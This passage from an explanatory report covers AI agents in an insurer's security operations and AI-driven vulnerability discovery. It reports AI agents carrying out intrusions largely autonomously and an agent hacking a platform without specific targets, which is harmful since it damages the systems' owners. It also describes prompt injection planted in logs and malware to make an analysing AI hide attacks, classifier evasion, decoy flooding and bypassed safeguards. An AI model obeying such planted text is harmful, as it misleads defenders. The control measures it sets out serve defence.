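The formula assumes that acting prevents the whole loss and costs nothing extra when the attack is real. The second assumption is reasonable for a laptop that staff would have to isolate anyway. But taking down the claims server stops payments whether or not there is an attack, and it would not be worth losing $100,000 to prevent a $20,000 loss. An intruder on that server could also do far more than $20,000 of damage. If L were $2 million, the threshold would fall to about 5%. The insurer therefore needs a separate estimate of L for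 each kind of system.

Reversible actions have a lower C because the harm stops when someone undoes the mistake. If a claims handler without a laptop costs the insurer $100 an hour and the help desk takes five hours to reconnect the laptop, C is $500. If the help desk takes one hour, C is $100 and the threshold falls to 0.5%. Wiping the laptop could destroy work that nobody can restore. An agent should therefore isolate machines rather than wipe them, and suspend accounts rather than delete them.

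The triage agent also acts without human approval when it closes an alert. If ten minutes of an analyst's time costs $10, reading an alert is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 10/20,000, or 0.05%, provided the analyst would recognise the attack. In the earlier example, about one in 980 (0.1%) of the alerts that the agent dismissed was real. On these figures, the agent closes too many alerts, and analysts should read at least the ones it is least sure about.

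This depends on a reliable estimate of p, the probability that an alert is a real attack. If the agent estimates p at 90%, the SOC should check whether about 90% of past alerts with that estimate were real attacks.

### How fast intruders move

Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals' average breakout time in 2025 was 29 minutes, 65% faster than in 2024, and that the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. An analyst who needs ten minutes to read an alert could stop the average intruder if the alert came early and the analyst began at once, but could not stop the fastest one.

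Speed affects the threshold because the insurer usually chooses between acting now and waiting for an analyst. Let q be the chance that the intruder does the damage before the analyst decides. If the analyst then decides correctly, waiting risks only qL, and acting at once pays when

p > C/(C + qL).

With the invented figures, the threshold for a laptop falls from 11% to 3% as q rises from 20% to 80%. For the claims server, it falls only from 96% to 86%. Faster intruders therefore strengthen the case for isolating laptops automatically much more than the case for taking down servers.

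AI now runs large parts of some intrusions. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation in which people chose the targets and AI found vulnerabilities, exploited them, moved between systems and stole data. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale attack that AI had carried out largely without human intervention.

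A year later, Google reported an attack in which no person directed any stage. The apparent targets were French media, entertainment and education websites, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the source of that finding, describes a wider move from basic prompting to multi-agent systems. Otto also mentions that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the development platform Hugging Face, apparently without aiming at specific targets.

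*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of a ransom attack investigated by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. A human attacker got in through a public interface and used AI agents to map the company's network, search its source code and seize administrator credentials. The agents used more than 50 known techniques and did not need any previously unknown flaw. In less than ten hours, they did work that would normally take human teams about two weeks. The attacker also had an agent leave behind an 80-page report on the company's security weaknesses.

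Other attackers have worked at a similar pace. CyberInsider reports that one criminal used several agents to build and launch a large credential theft operation in under six hours. CyberScoop, citing an Anthropic report, says members of a criminal group collected 2,100 cloud access tokens from 40 corporate customers' accounts in 34 hours, or about one a minute.

These attacks are often easy to notice. Google's researchers found that automated attackers gave up stealth for speed, according to Otto. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also reports that attackers' agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces. These included section headings and reasoning notes in the agents' scripts, according to a news article on the research, *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026). One agent ran about 800 different commands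 in 140 minutes of activity, roughly one every ten seconds. A SOC might therefore detect such an intruder easily and still respond too late.

The evidence does not show how common AI-run intrusions are. It comes from companies that sell security products or AI models, and covers only attacks they noticed. Anthropic, for example, concluded from 832 banned accounts that attacks were becoming more autonomous, but it had included only accounts with enough detail to analyse.

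### Outages and careless approvals

Security software can do more damage than an intruder because it runs with high privileges on almost every machine. In April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to wrongly flag a Windows system file as a virus. The software automatically removed or blocked the file, and many computers running Windows XP restarted repeatedly. On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

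An AI agent could make the same kind of mistake on many machines at once, although neither outage resulted from an agent's decision. If a routine software update looked like malware to the triage agent, it might isolate all 1,000 of the insurer's laptops. The harm would be much more than 1,000 times that of one wrong isolation, because colleagues could no longer cover for each other and claims would go unpaid. The insurer could let the agent isolate at most five laptops an hour without approval. This would slow the response to malware that was spreading, so the analyst on duty would need a quick way to raise the limit.

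Requiring approval for everything would not solve the problem, because people approve requests without checking them. In September 2022, an intruder with an Uber contractor's password kept triggering login approval requests until the contractor accepted one. Microsoft's phishing trial showed that analysts also tend to trust an AI system's verdict.

The insurer can measure how much protection it gets from requiring an analyst's approval. Over three months, testers could insert 20 unjustified requests to isolate a server, with software blocking the isolation if an analyst approves. If analysts approve eight of them, requiring approval stops only about 60% of such mistakes. Each request should show the log entries before the agent's conclusion, and the agent should make few enough requests that analysts have time to read them.

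### Attacks on the defending AI

An intruder who expects AI to examine an attack can prepare for it. One method is evasion, such as altering malware until a classifier accepts it. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber got Cylance's AI-based antivirus product to accept known malware by adding harmless text from a video game. The classifier had learned to treat that text as a sign of a legitimate program, and adding it did not stop the malware from working. A second detector that monitors what a program does, rather than what its file contains, could still catch such malware.

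Intruders can also plant instructions for a language model to read. CrowdStrike found that attackers had put malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations, though these were not necessarily security tools. In June 2025, Check Point Research described a malware sample containing an instruction for any AI system analysing it to report that it had found no malware. The instruction failed against the models Check Point tested, but it shows that malware writers have begun to take AI analysis into account.

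The insurer's triage agent reads a lot of text that outsiders can influence. File names, email subject lines and parts of web requests end up in security logs, and employees paste suspicious messages into help desk tickets. An instruction planted in this text could make the agent hide a real intrusion or isolate a harmless laptop, perhaps the one used by the analyst investigating the attack.

The usual defences against prompt injection apply here too. The software around the agent could also let it close an alert only if the evidence comes from a source the intruder is unlikely to control. A note in a log that a midnight login was "planned maintenance" would not count, but a matching entry in the maintenance calendar would. An intruder with an administrator's password might be able to change the calendar as well, so alerts about administrators' accounts should always go to an analyst.

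A third method is to flood the SOC with decoy alerts. As early as 2001, a publicly available tool called Stick generated traffic that imitated known attacks to overwhelm intrusion detectors. Suppose an intruder sets off 5,000 decoys at the insurer. Good decoys look like real attacks, so the triage agent might pass on 95% of them, as it does with real attacks. Analysts would then face 4,750 alerts and almost 800 hours of work. If the agent instead dismissed 98% of the decoys, as it does with ordinary false alerts, the remaining 100 would take analysts about 17 hours.

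The SOC can reduce this work by grouping alerts with the same source and pattern into one case. It can also reserve some analysts for alerts about the most important systems. A sudden flood of alerts is itself worth investigating, because the intruder may be using it to hide something.

Decoys are harder to notice when ordinary activity already sets off many alerts. Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* reports that CrowdStrike's analysts receive more than 14 million detection leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year. That is roughly one notification for every 140,000 leads, although several leads may belong to the same incident. Companies' own AI agents also trigger leads, and in the first quarter of 2026 they triggered 2.5 times as many as people did, according to Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger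 Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026).

### Limits for the insurer's triage agent

The insurer can decide how much to delegate to the agent for each action and enforce those limits in ordinary software rather than in the agent's instructions.

| Action | Degree of delegation | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs and summarise alerts | Acts alone | Read-only access |
| Close an alert | Acts alone | Requires independent evidence; not allowed for servers or administrators' accounts |
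| Isolate a laptop | Acts alone | Five an hour; analysts can reconnect a laptop remotely |
| Isolate a server | Acts after approval | A separate program does it, using an account the agent cannot access |
| Wipe a machine or delete an account | Recommends | The agent has no tool for this |
| Change logs, detection rules or its own permissions | None | The agent has no access |

The insurer also needs a log that the agent cannot alter. The software that runs the agent's tools should send a copy of each alert, prompt, tool request and result to a separate system where the agent's account has no permissions. The agent's own explanation is useful but does not prove what happened, because an agent misled by planted text may repeat the intruder's false story.

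The analyst on duty must be able to switch the agent off without a manager's permission. The switch should disable the agent's account and cancel its access keys, and it must not depend on the agent or its supplier. Laptops that the agent has isolated should stay isolated until an analyst has checked them. Otherwise, an intruder could free a compromised laptop by causing the agent to be switched off.

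Without the agent, the analysts would again face about 1,000 alerts a day, so the insurer needs a simpler fallback. Fixed rules could isolate laptops that show clear signs of known malware and sort the other alerts by the importance of the affected system. Staff should practise switching to these rules, including at night.

The triage agent belongs in the same inventory and risk assessment as the office assistant and the fraud-scoring model, with the head of the SOC as its owner. A security team may overlook the agent's risks if it sees the agent only as a safeguard, although Megas and colleagues cover such risks under Defend.

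The risk register should cover both wrongful isolations and missed attacks. If the agent wrongly isolated two laptops a week, it would cost about $52,000 a year, more than two missed attacks at $20,000 each. Testers from outside the SOC could estimate how often planted text would work by staging attacks with misleading log entries and counting how many of the resulting alerts the agent closes.

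## Finding, ranking and repairing vulnerabilities with AI

The triage agent deals with intruders who are already inside. Repairing flaws in the insurer's software before attackers use them can keep some intruders out. This work has six steps: find a flaw, confirm it is real, rank it against other flaws, write a repair (a patch), test the patch, and deploy it to every machine that needs it.

### How AI works at each step

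Suppose the insurer's claims website uses an open-source component to read customers' photos. Each photo file includes the image's height in rows, and the component reserves memory for that many rows without checking how many the file contains. A file with extra rows makes the component write past the reserved memory, which can crash the website or let an attacker run code on it.

1. **Find.** A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program millions of altered inputs and watches for crashes. Many of its random files fail the first format check and never reach the flaw. A language model can read the code and write a script that produces valid photo files for the fuzzer to alter. Program analysis, which traces how data moves through code, can show the model where outside data reaches a risky operation.
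2. **Confirm.** The system runs the component on a suspicious file. If the component crashes every time, the file proves that the flaw exists.
3. **Rank.** The maintainers, who look after the component, and the companies that use it decide how urgent the flaw is.
4. **Repair.** The model gets the crash report and the code, works out the cause and drafts a patch. Here, the patch would compare the stated height with the number of rows in the file.
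5. **Test.** Ordinary software builds the patched component, tries the crashing file again and runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, the model gets the result and tries again.
6. **Deploy.** The maintainers release a new version, and the insurer installs it.

A patch can pass all the tests in step 5 and still be wrong. It might reject only files with the exact height that caused the crash, so an attacker could get past it by changing the height. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of AI systems that find and repair flaws, describes two extra checks. Some systems ask a language model whether the patch removes the cause of the crash, and some run the fuzzer again on the patched program.

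People still have to review security patches written by AI. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviews a co-author of a study that found half of such patches don't work.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws themselves. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these results for all the teams together:

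| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 63 |
| Planted flaws that the teams found | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws that the teams patched | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws that the teams found | 18 |
| Patches for real flaws | 11 |
| Average time to submit a patch | 45 minutes |
| Average cost per task | About $152 |

The cost per task covers more than patches. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task could also be an input that triggered a flaw, a correct judgement on a bug report, or a bundle that linked these results. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched.

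Many of the flaws were not very hard to find. Zhang and colleagues later ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs under ideal conditions, and it found 34 of the 63. These included 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often need a more complicated structure. When the researchers gave the crashing inputs to the coding agent Claude Code, running a model that was already several months old, it correctly patched 33 of the 63.

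Reliability decided much of the ranking, so the final measured engineering as well as the ability to find flaws. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, largely because its system kept running after the second- and third-placed systems had stopped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied the basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists found 83 flaws in real software in a follow-up that ended in March 2026.

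### What the laboratories' programmes have found and fixed

AI laboratories now run larger programmes on real software. Google introduced Big Sleep, which looks for flaws, in 2024 and CodeMender, which drafts patches, in 2025. OpenAI announced a security agent called Aardvark in 2025 and has since started Daybreak, which gives defenders early access to its models.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026. It gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic publishes running counts of how many flaws get through each step. The first four figures below, for 2 November, come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

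| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model reported | 37,966 |
| Candidates that external reviewers had checked | 6,376 |
| Candidates that they confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that Anthropic knew to be fixed | 217 or 629 |

The last row has two figures because the sources differ. Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 fixes, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 at the end of the month. Maintainers had therefore fixed either 4% or 12% of the disclosed flaws. Both figures could be too low, since maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

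A much more critical article from the security firm VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates and calls the result a "staggering failure". That comparison is unfair to the maintainers, who had not yet heard about most of the candidates. The trend is still poor. Between 8 September and 2 November, the list gained 11,813 candidates but only 15 fixes.

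False reports are also hard to count. The reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they checked, but 83% of all candidates had no outside review. From 26 August to 2 November, reviewers checked 1,368 more candidates, but the number of confirmed flaws rose by 1,433, so Anthropic must have changed the status of at least 65 earlier candidates.

Results are less flattering for OSS Scanner, a service that sends the model's findings to participating open-source projects without human review. By November, the maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports they received from the service. They decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. Curl is only one program and is heavily checked, so other projects may get more useful reports, but human review spares maintainers a lot of work.

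### Ranking by severity and by likelihood

No company can install every patch at once, and CVSS scores do not show which flaws criminals are likely to exploit. Two other sources help identify those flaws.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers somewhere will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It uses a statistical model based on features of the flaw and records of past attacks. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the scores. Organizations such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keep lists of flaws that attackers have already exploited, called known exploited vulnerabilities.

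Suppose the insurer has to rank three flaws:

| Invented flaw | CVSS | EPSS | Known to be exploited | Where it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: database software | 9.8 | 1% | No | A test machine with made-up data and no outside connection |
| B: photo component | 8.1 | 30% | No | The public claims website |
| C: remote-access gateway | 7.2 | 12% | Yes | The point where staff log in from home |

Ranking by CVSS severity alone gives the order A, B, C, and ranking by EPSS gives B, C, A. The insurer should repair C first, because evidence that criminals already use a flaw should outweigh a forecast that they might. B comes next because strangers can send files to the affected system. A can wait, even though CVSS ranks it first, because no outsider can reach the machine it is on.

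An EPSS score of 30% means a 30% chance that the flaw will be used to attack at least one user somewhere, not the insurer in particular. The score is based on past behaviour, so it may be too low if AI suddenly makes an attack much easier to build. Lists of exploited flaws include a flaw only after somebody has noticed an attack. Neither source covers flaws that do not yet have a CVE identifier, or most learned weaknesses in AI models, which no patch fixes.

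### The bottleneck after discovery

Finding flaws is getting faster, but people still have to assess the reports, approve the patches and install them. If those steps do not speed up too, the number of known but unpatched flaws will grow.

curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has seen both bad and good AI reports. In early 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because it was receiving so many invented ones. By the autumn, most reports were technically sound, but there were many more of them. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, explains that each takes hours or days to assess, while the fix is usually quick. Several people may report the same flaw because they run the same tools, and many reports describe an ordinary bug that gives an attacker nothing.

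This limits how much AI patches can help. Suppose a volunteer has ten hours a week and needs eight to assess a report and two to fix the flaw, and so can handle one report a week. A perfect patch with every report would raise that only to 1.25. If AI also doubled the number of reports to two a week, the backlog would still grow by 39 reports a year.

Better-staffed projects can keep up. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity, and that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. After Mozilla gained access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The bottleneck is therefore partly a shortage of paid staff, which more funding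 can relieve.

The workload has grown for everyone else as well. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. At about 315 a day, the National Vulnerability Database's staff would have to finish one every four and a half minutes, day and night, if they scored each one themselves. AI probably caused much of the increase, but Glasswing directly accounts for little of it. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of the year's CVE records, or about 0.5%, to Anthropic.

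Organizations are also limited in how quickly they can safely deploy patches. Microsoft released 622 fixes on one day in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that hurried patches may have caused the outages.

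A fix can also exist without reaching the version people use. Maintainers usually repair the newest code first and then have to copy the repair into older versions they still support. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research into repairs that were never copied. An insurer that asked only whether a flaw had been fixed could get a truthful "yes" and still be running the vulnerable version.

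### From a public fix to a working attack

Open-source developers often publish the code for a repair before they release the version that contains it. Anyone can compare the old and new code to see what was wrong. This comparison used to take a skilled person a lot of time, so the delay before the release was less dangerous.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They gave it the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped for each of six Firefox releases. For all six, the model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12.

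The set-up cost over $100,000, including early experiments, which was much more than the individual attacks cost. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. A similar effort against Google's Chrome browser failed, though the researchers warn that a stronger model might succeed.

Keeping source code secret offers only limited protection. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The model built complete attacks from 8 of 21 patches, and each attack gave a user with few rights full control of the machine. It also built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox patches.

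More frequent releases give attackers less time to exploit a vulnerability between the moment its fix becomes public and the moment users can install it. If a fix becomes public at a random point in a weekly release cycle and an attack takes 48 hours to build, the attack will be ready before the release about 71% of the time (5/7). With daily releases, it would never be ready before the release, although users would still have to install the update in time. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, and Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, has moved to a two-week cycle.

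Someone who finds a flaw normally tells the maintainers privately and publishes it only after a deadline, so that they have time to repair it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this secrecy works less well now that AI agents can build attacks from small public clues.

Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. This is a reasonable argument against long secrecy, but the shorter deadline gives volunteer maintainers less time to fix each flaw. If they miss it, attackers will learn about the flaw before a patch exists. Anthropic plans to send a patch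 with its reports where possible, limit how many reports it sends to one project at a time, and agree on longer deadlines for flaws that take longer to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure.

### The open-weight gap

A supplier can refuse criminals access to a model that runs on its own servers, but not to an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The delay before open-weight models catch up therefore gives defenders some time to use the best models first.

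In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates for the research organisation Epoch AI how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber tests was GLM-5.3, which scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar delay on the institute's own tests: four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

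If a restricted model finds a flaw in January, a model that anyone can download may be able to find it by August. In that time, somebody has to confirm the flaw, repair it and get the patch to users. The Glasswing figures suggest that this often takes too long. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures that Openwall (2026) reproduced. In November, 629 fixes were known. Even if all of them were for flaws disclosed by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws still had no known fix.

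The interval of six to seven months applies only to unpublished flaws, so it is not the time the insurer has to install a patch. Once a fix is public, an attacker no longer needs to find the flaw, and GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to build an attack on Firefox.

Defenders may also have less time than the test scores suggest, because some criminals may get round the safeguards on closed models. The safeguards on open-weight models take little effort to bypass. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues also met no refusals when they asked the model to attack Firefox.

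### Who gains, attackers or defenders

Defenders can examine their own code before they release it, and one repair protects every user who installs it. Mozilla expects this to shift the balance in defenders' favour. Its developers used to think it unrealistic to remove every exploitable flaw, so they tried to make attacks very expensive. In a post discussed in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), they write that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". Firefox's 423 repairs in a month make that plausible for a well-funded browser with automatic updates.

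Attackers need only one unrepaired flaw in their target. They do not have to check that an attack works on every machine or keep a claims website running while they test it. Uren (2026) reports that the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June 2026 that AI was shrinking the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks.

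Evidence of actual attacks is less alarming than the experiments. VulnCheck knows of criminals using only two of Anthropic's 442 flaws. That partly reflects the programme's purpose, since defenders heard about many of the flaws first. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws by September. Sanabria attributes this to criminals' continued success with flaws that are years old, which gives them little reason to look for new ones.

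October was worse, with several critical flaws, including ones in GitLab, becoming public in quick succession. Some commentators called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers it the moment when the risks began to materialise, but also sees the strain on security teams as a sign that people are repairing the internet. A wave of disclosures is consistent with both views, since it may reflect more attacks or more repairs.

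The answer probably depends on how quickly a company installs updates. Companies that install them within days benefit from every flaw that AI finds and maintainers repair, but attackers can use the same repairs to work out how to attack companies that take months. If old flaws are enough for most criminals, as Sanabria believes, the slow companies have the most to lose.

### What the insurer should change

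The insurer buys most of its software, so it can rarely write a patch itself. It can still control how quickly it learns about a flaw, how soon it installs the patch, and what an attacker could reach in the meantime.

The inventory should list each product's name and the components inside it. Otherwise, staff who read about a flaw in the photo component will not know that the claims website uses it. Each entry should show whether outsiders can reach the system. Supplier contracts should require a list of components, prompt notice of serious flaws, and confirmation that a repair is in the version the insurer runs.

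A single rule that staff install critical repairs within seven days is too slow for some flaws and needlessly strict for others. The insurer could set deadlines like these:

| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Attackers already use the flaw, and outsiders can reach the system | 24 hours, or disconnect the system |
| Outsiders can reach the system, or the flaw is in a browser or mail program | 3 days |
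| Only staff can reach the system | 14 days |
| An isolated test machine | The next monthly update |

Hurried patches can cause outages, so the insurer should install each one on a small group of machines first. With 1,000 laptops, it could update 50, wait a few hours and then update the rest. Staff also need a tested way to return to the previous version.

How long to test a patch depends on what a delay would cost. Suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of taking down the claims website, which would cost $100,000, and one more day of testing would prevent the outage. The extra day then saves $1,000 on average. If a successful attack would cost $2 million, the extra day is worthwhile only when the chance of one that day is below 0.05%. The insurer should usually skip the extra day for a flaw that criminals are already using.

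Some systems will have no patch, perhaps because the supplier has closed or a disclosure deadline passed before the maintainers finished one. Suppose the insurer still scans paper claims with a program that nobody supports. Administrators can put it on a separate network, block its access to the internet and allow it to send files only to the claims database. The SOC should watch that connection, and the program's owner should set a date for replacing the program.

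The insurer's own developers maintain the claims website's code, so they can also use AI to help find and repair flaws before release. They should ask for an input that triggers each reported flaw and review every patch themselves. They should also limit how many reports they take on at once, since scanning will produce reports much faster than a small team can check them.
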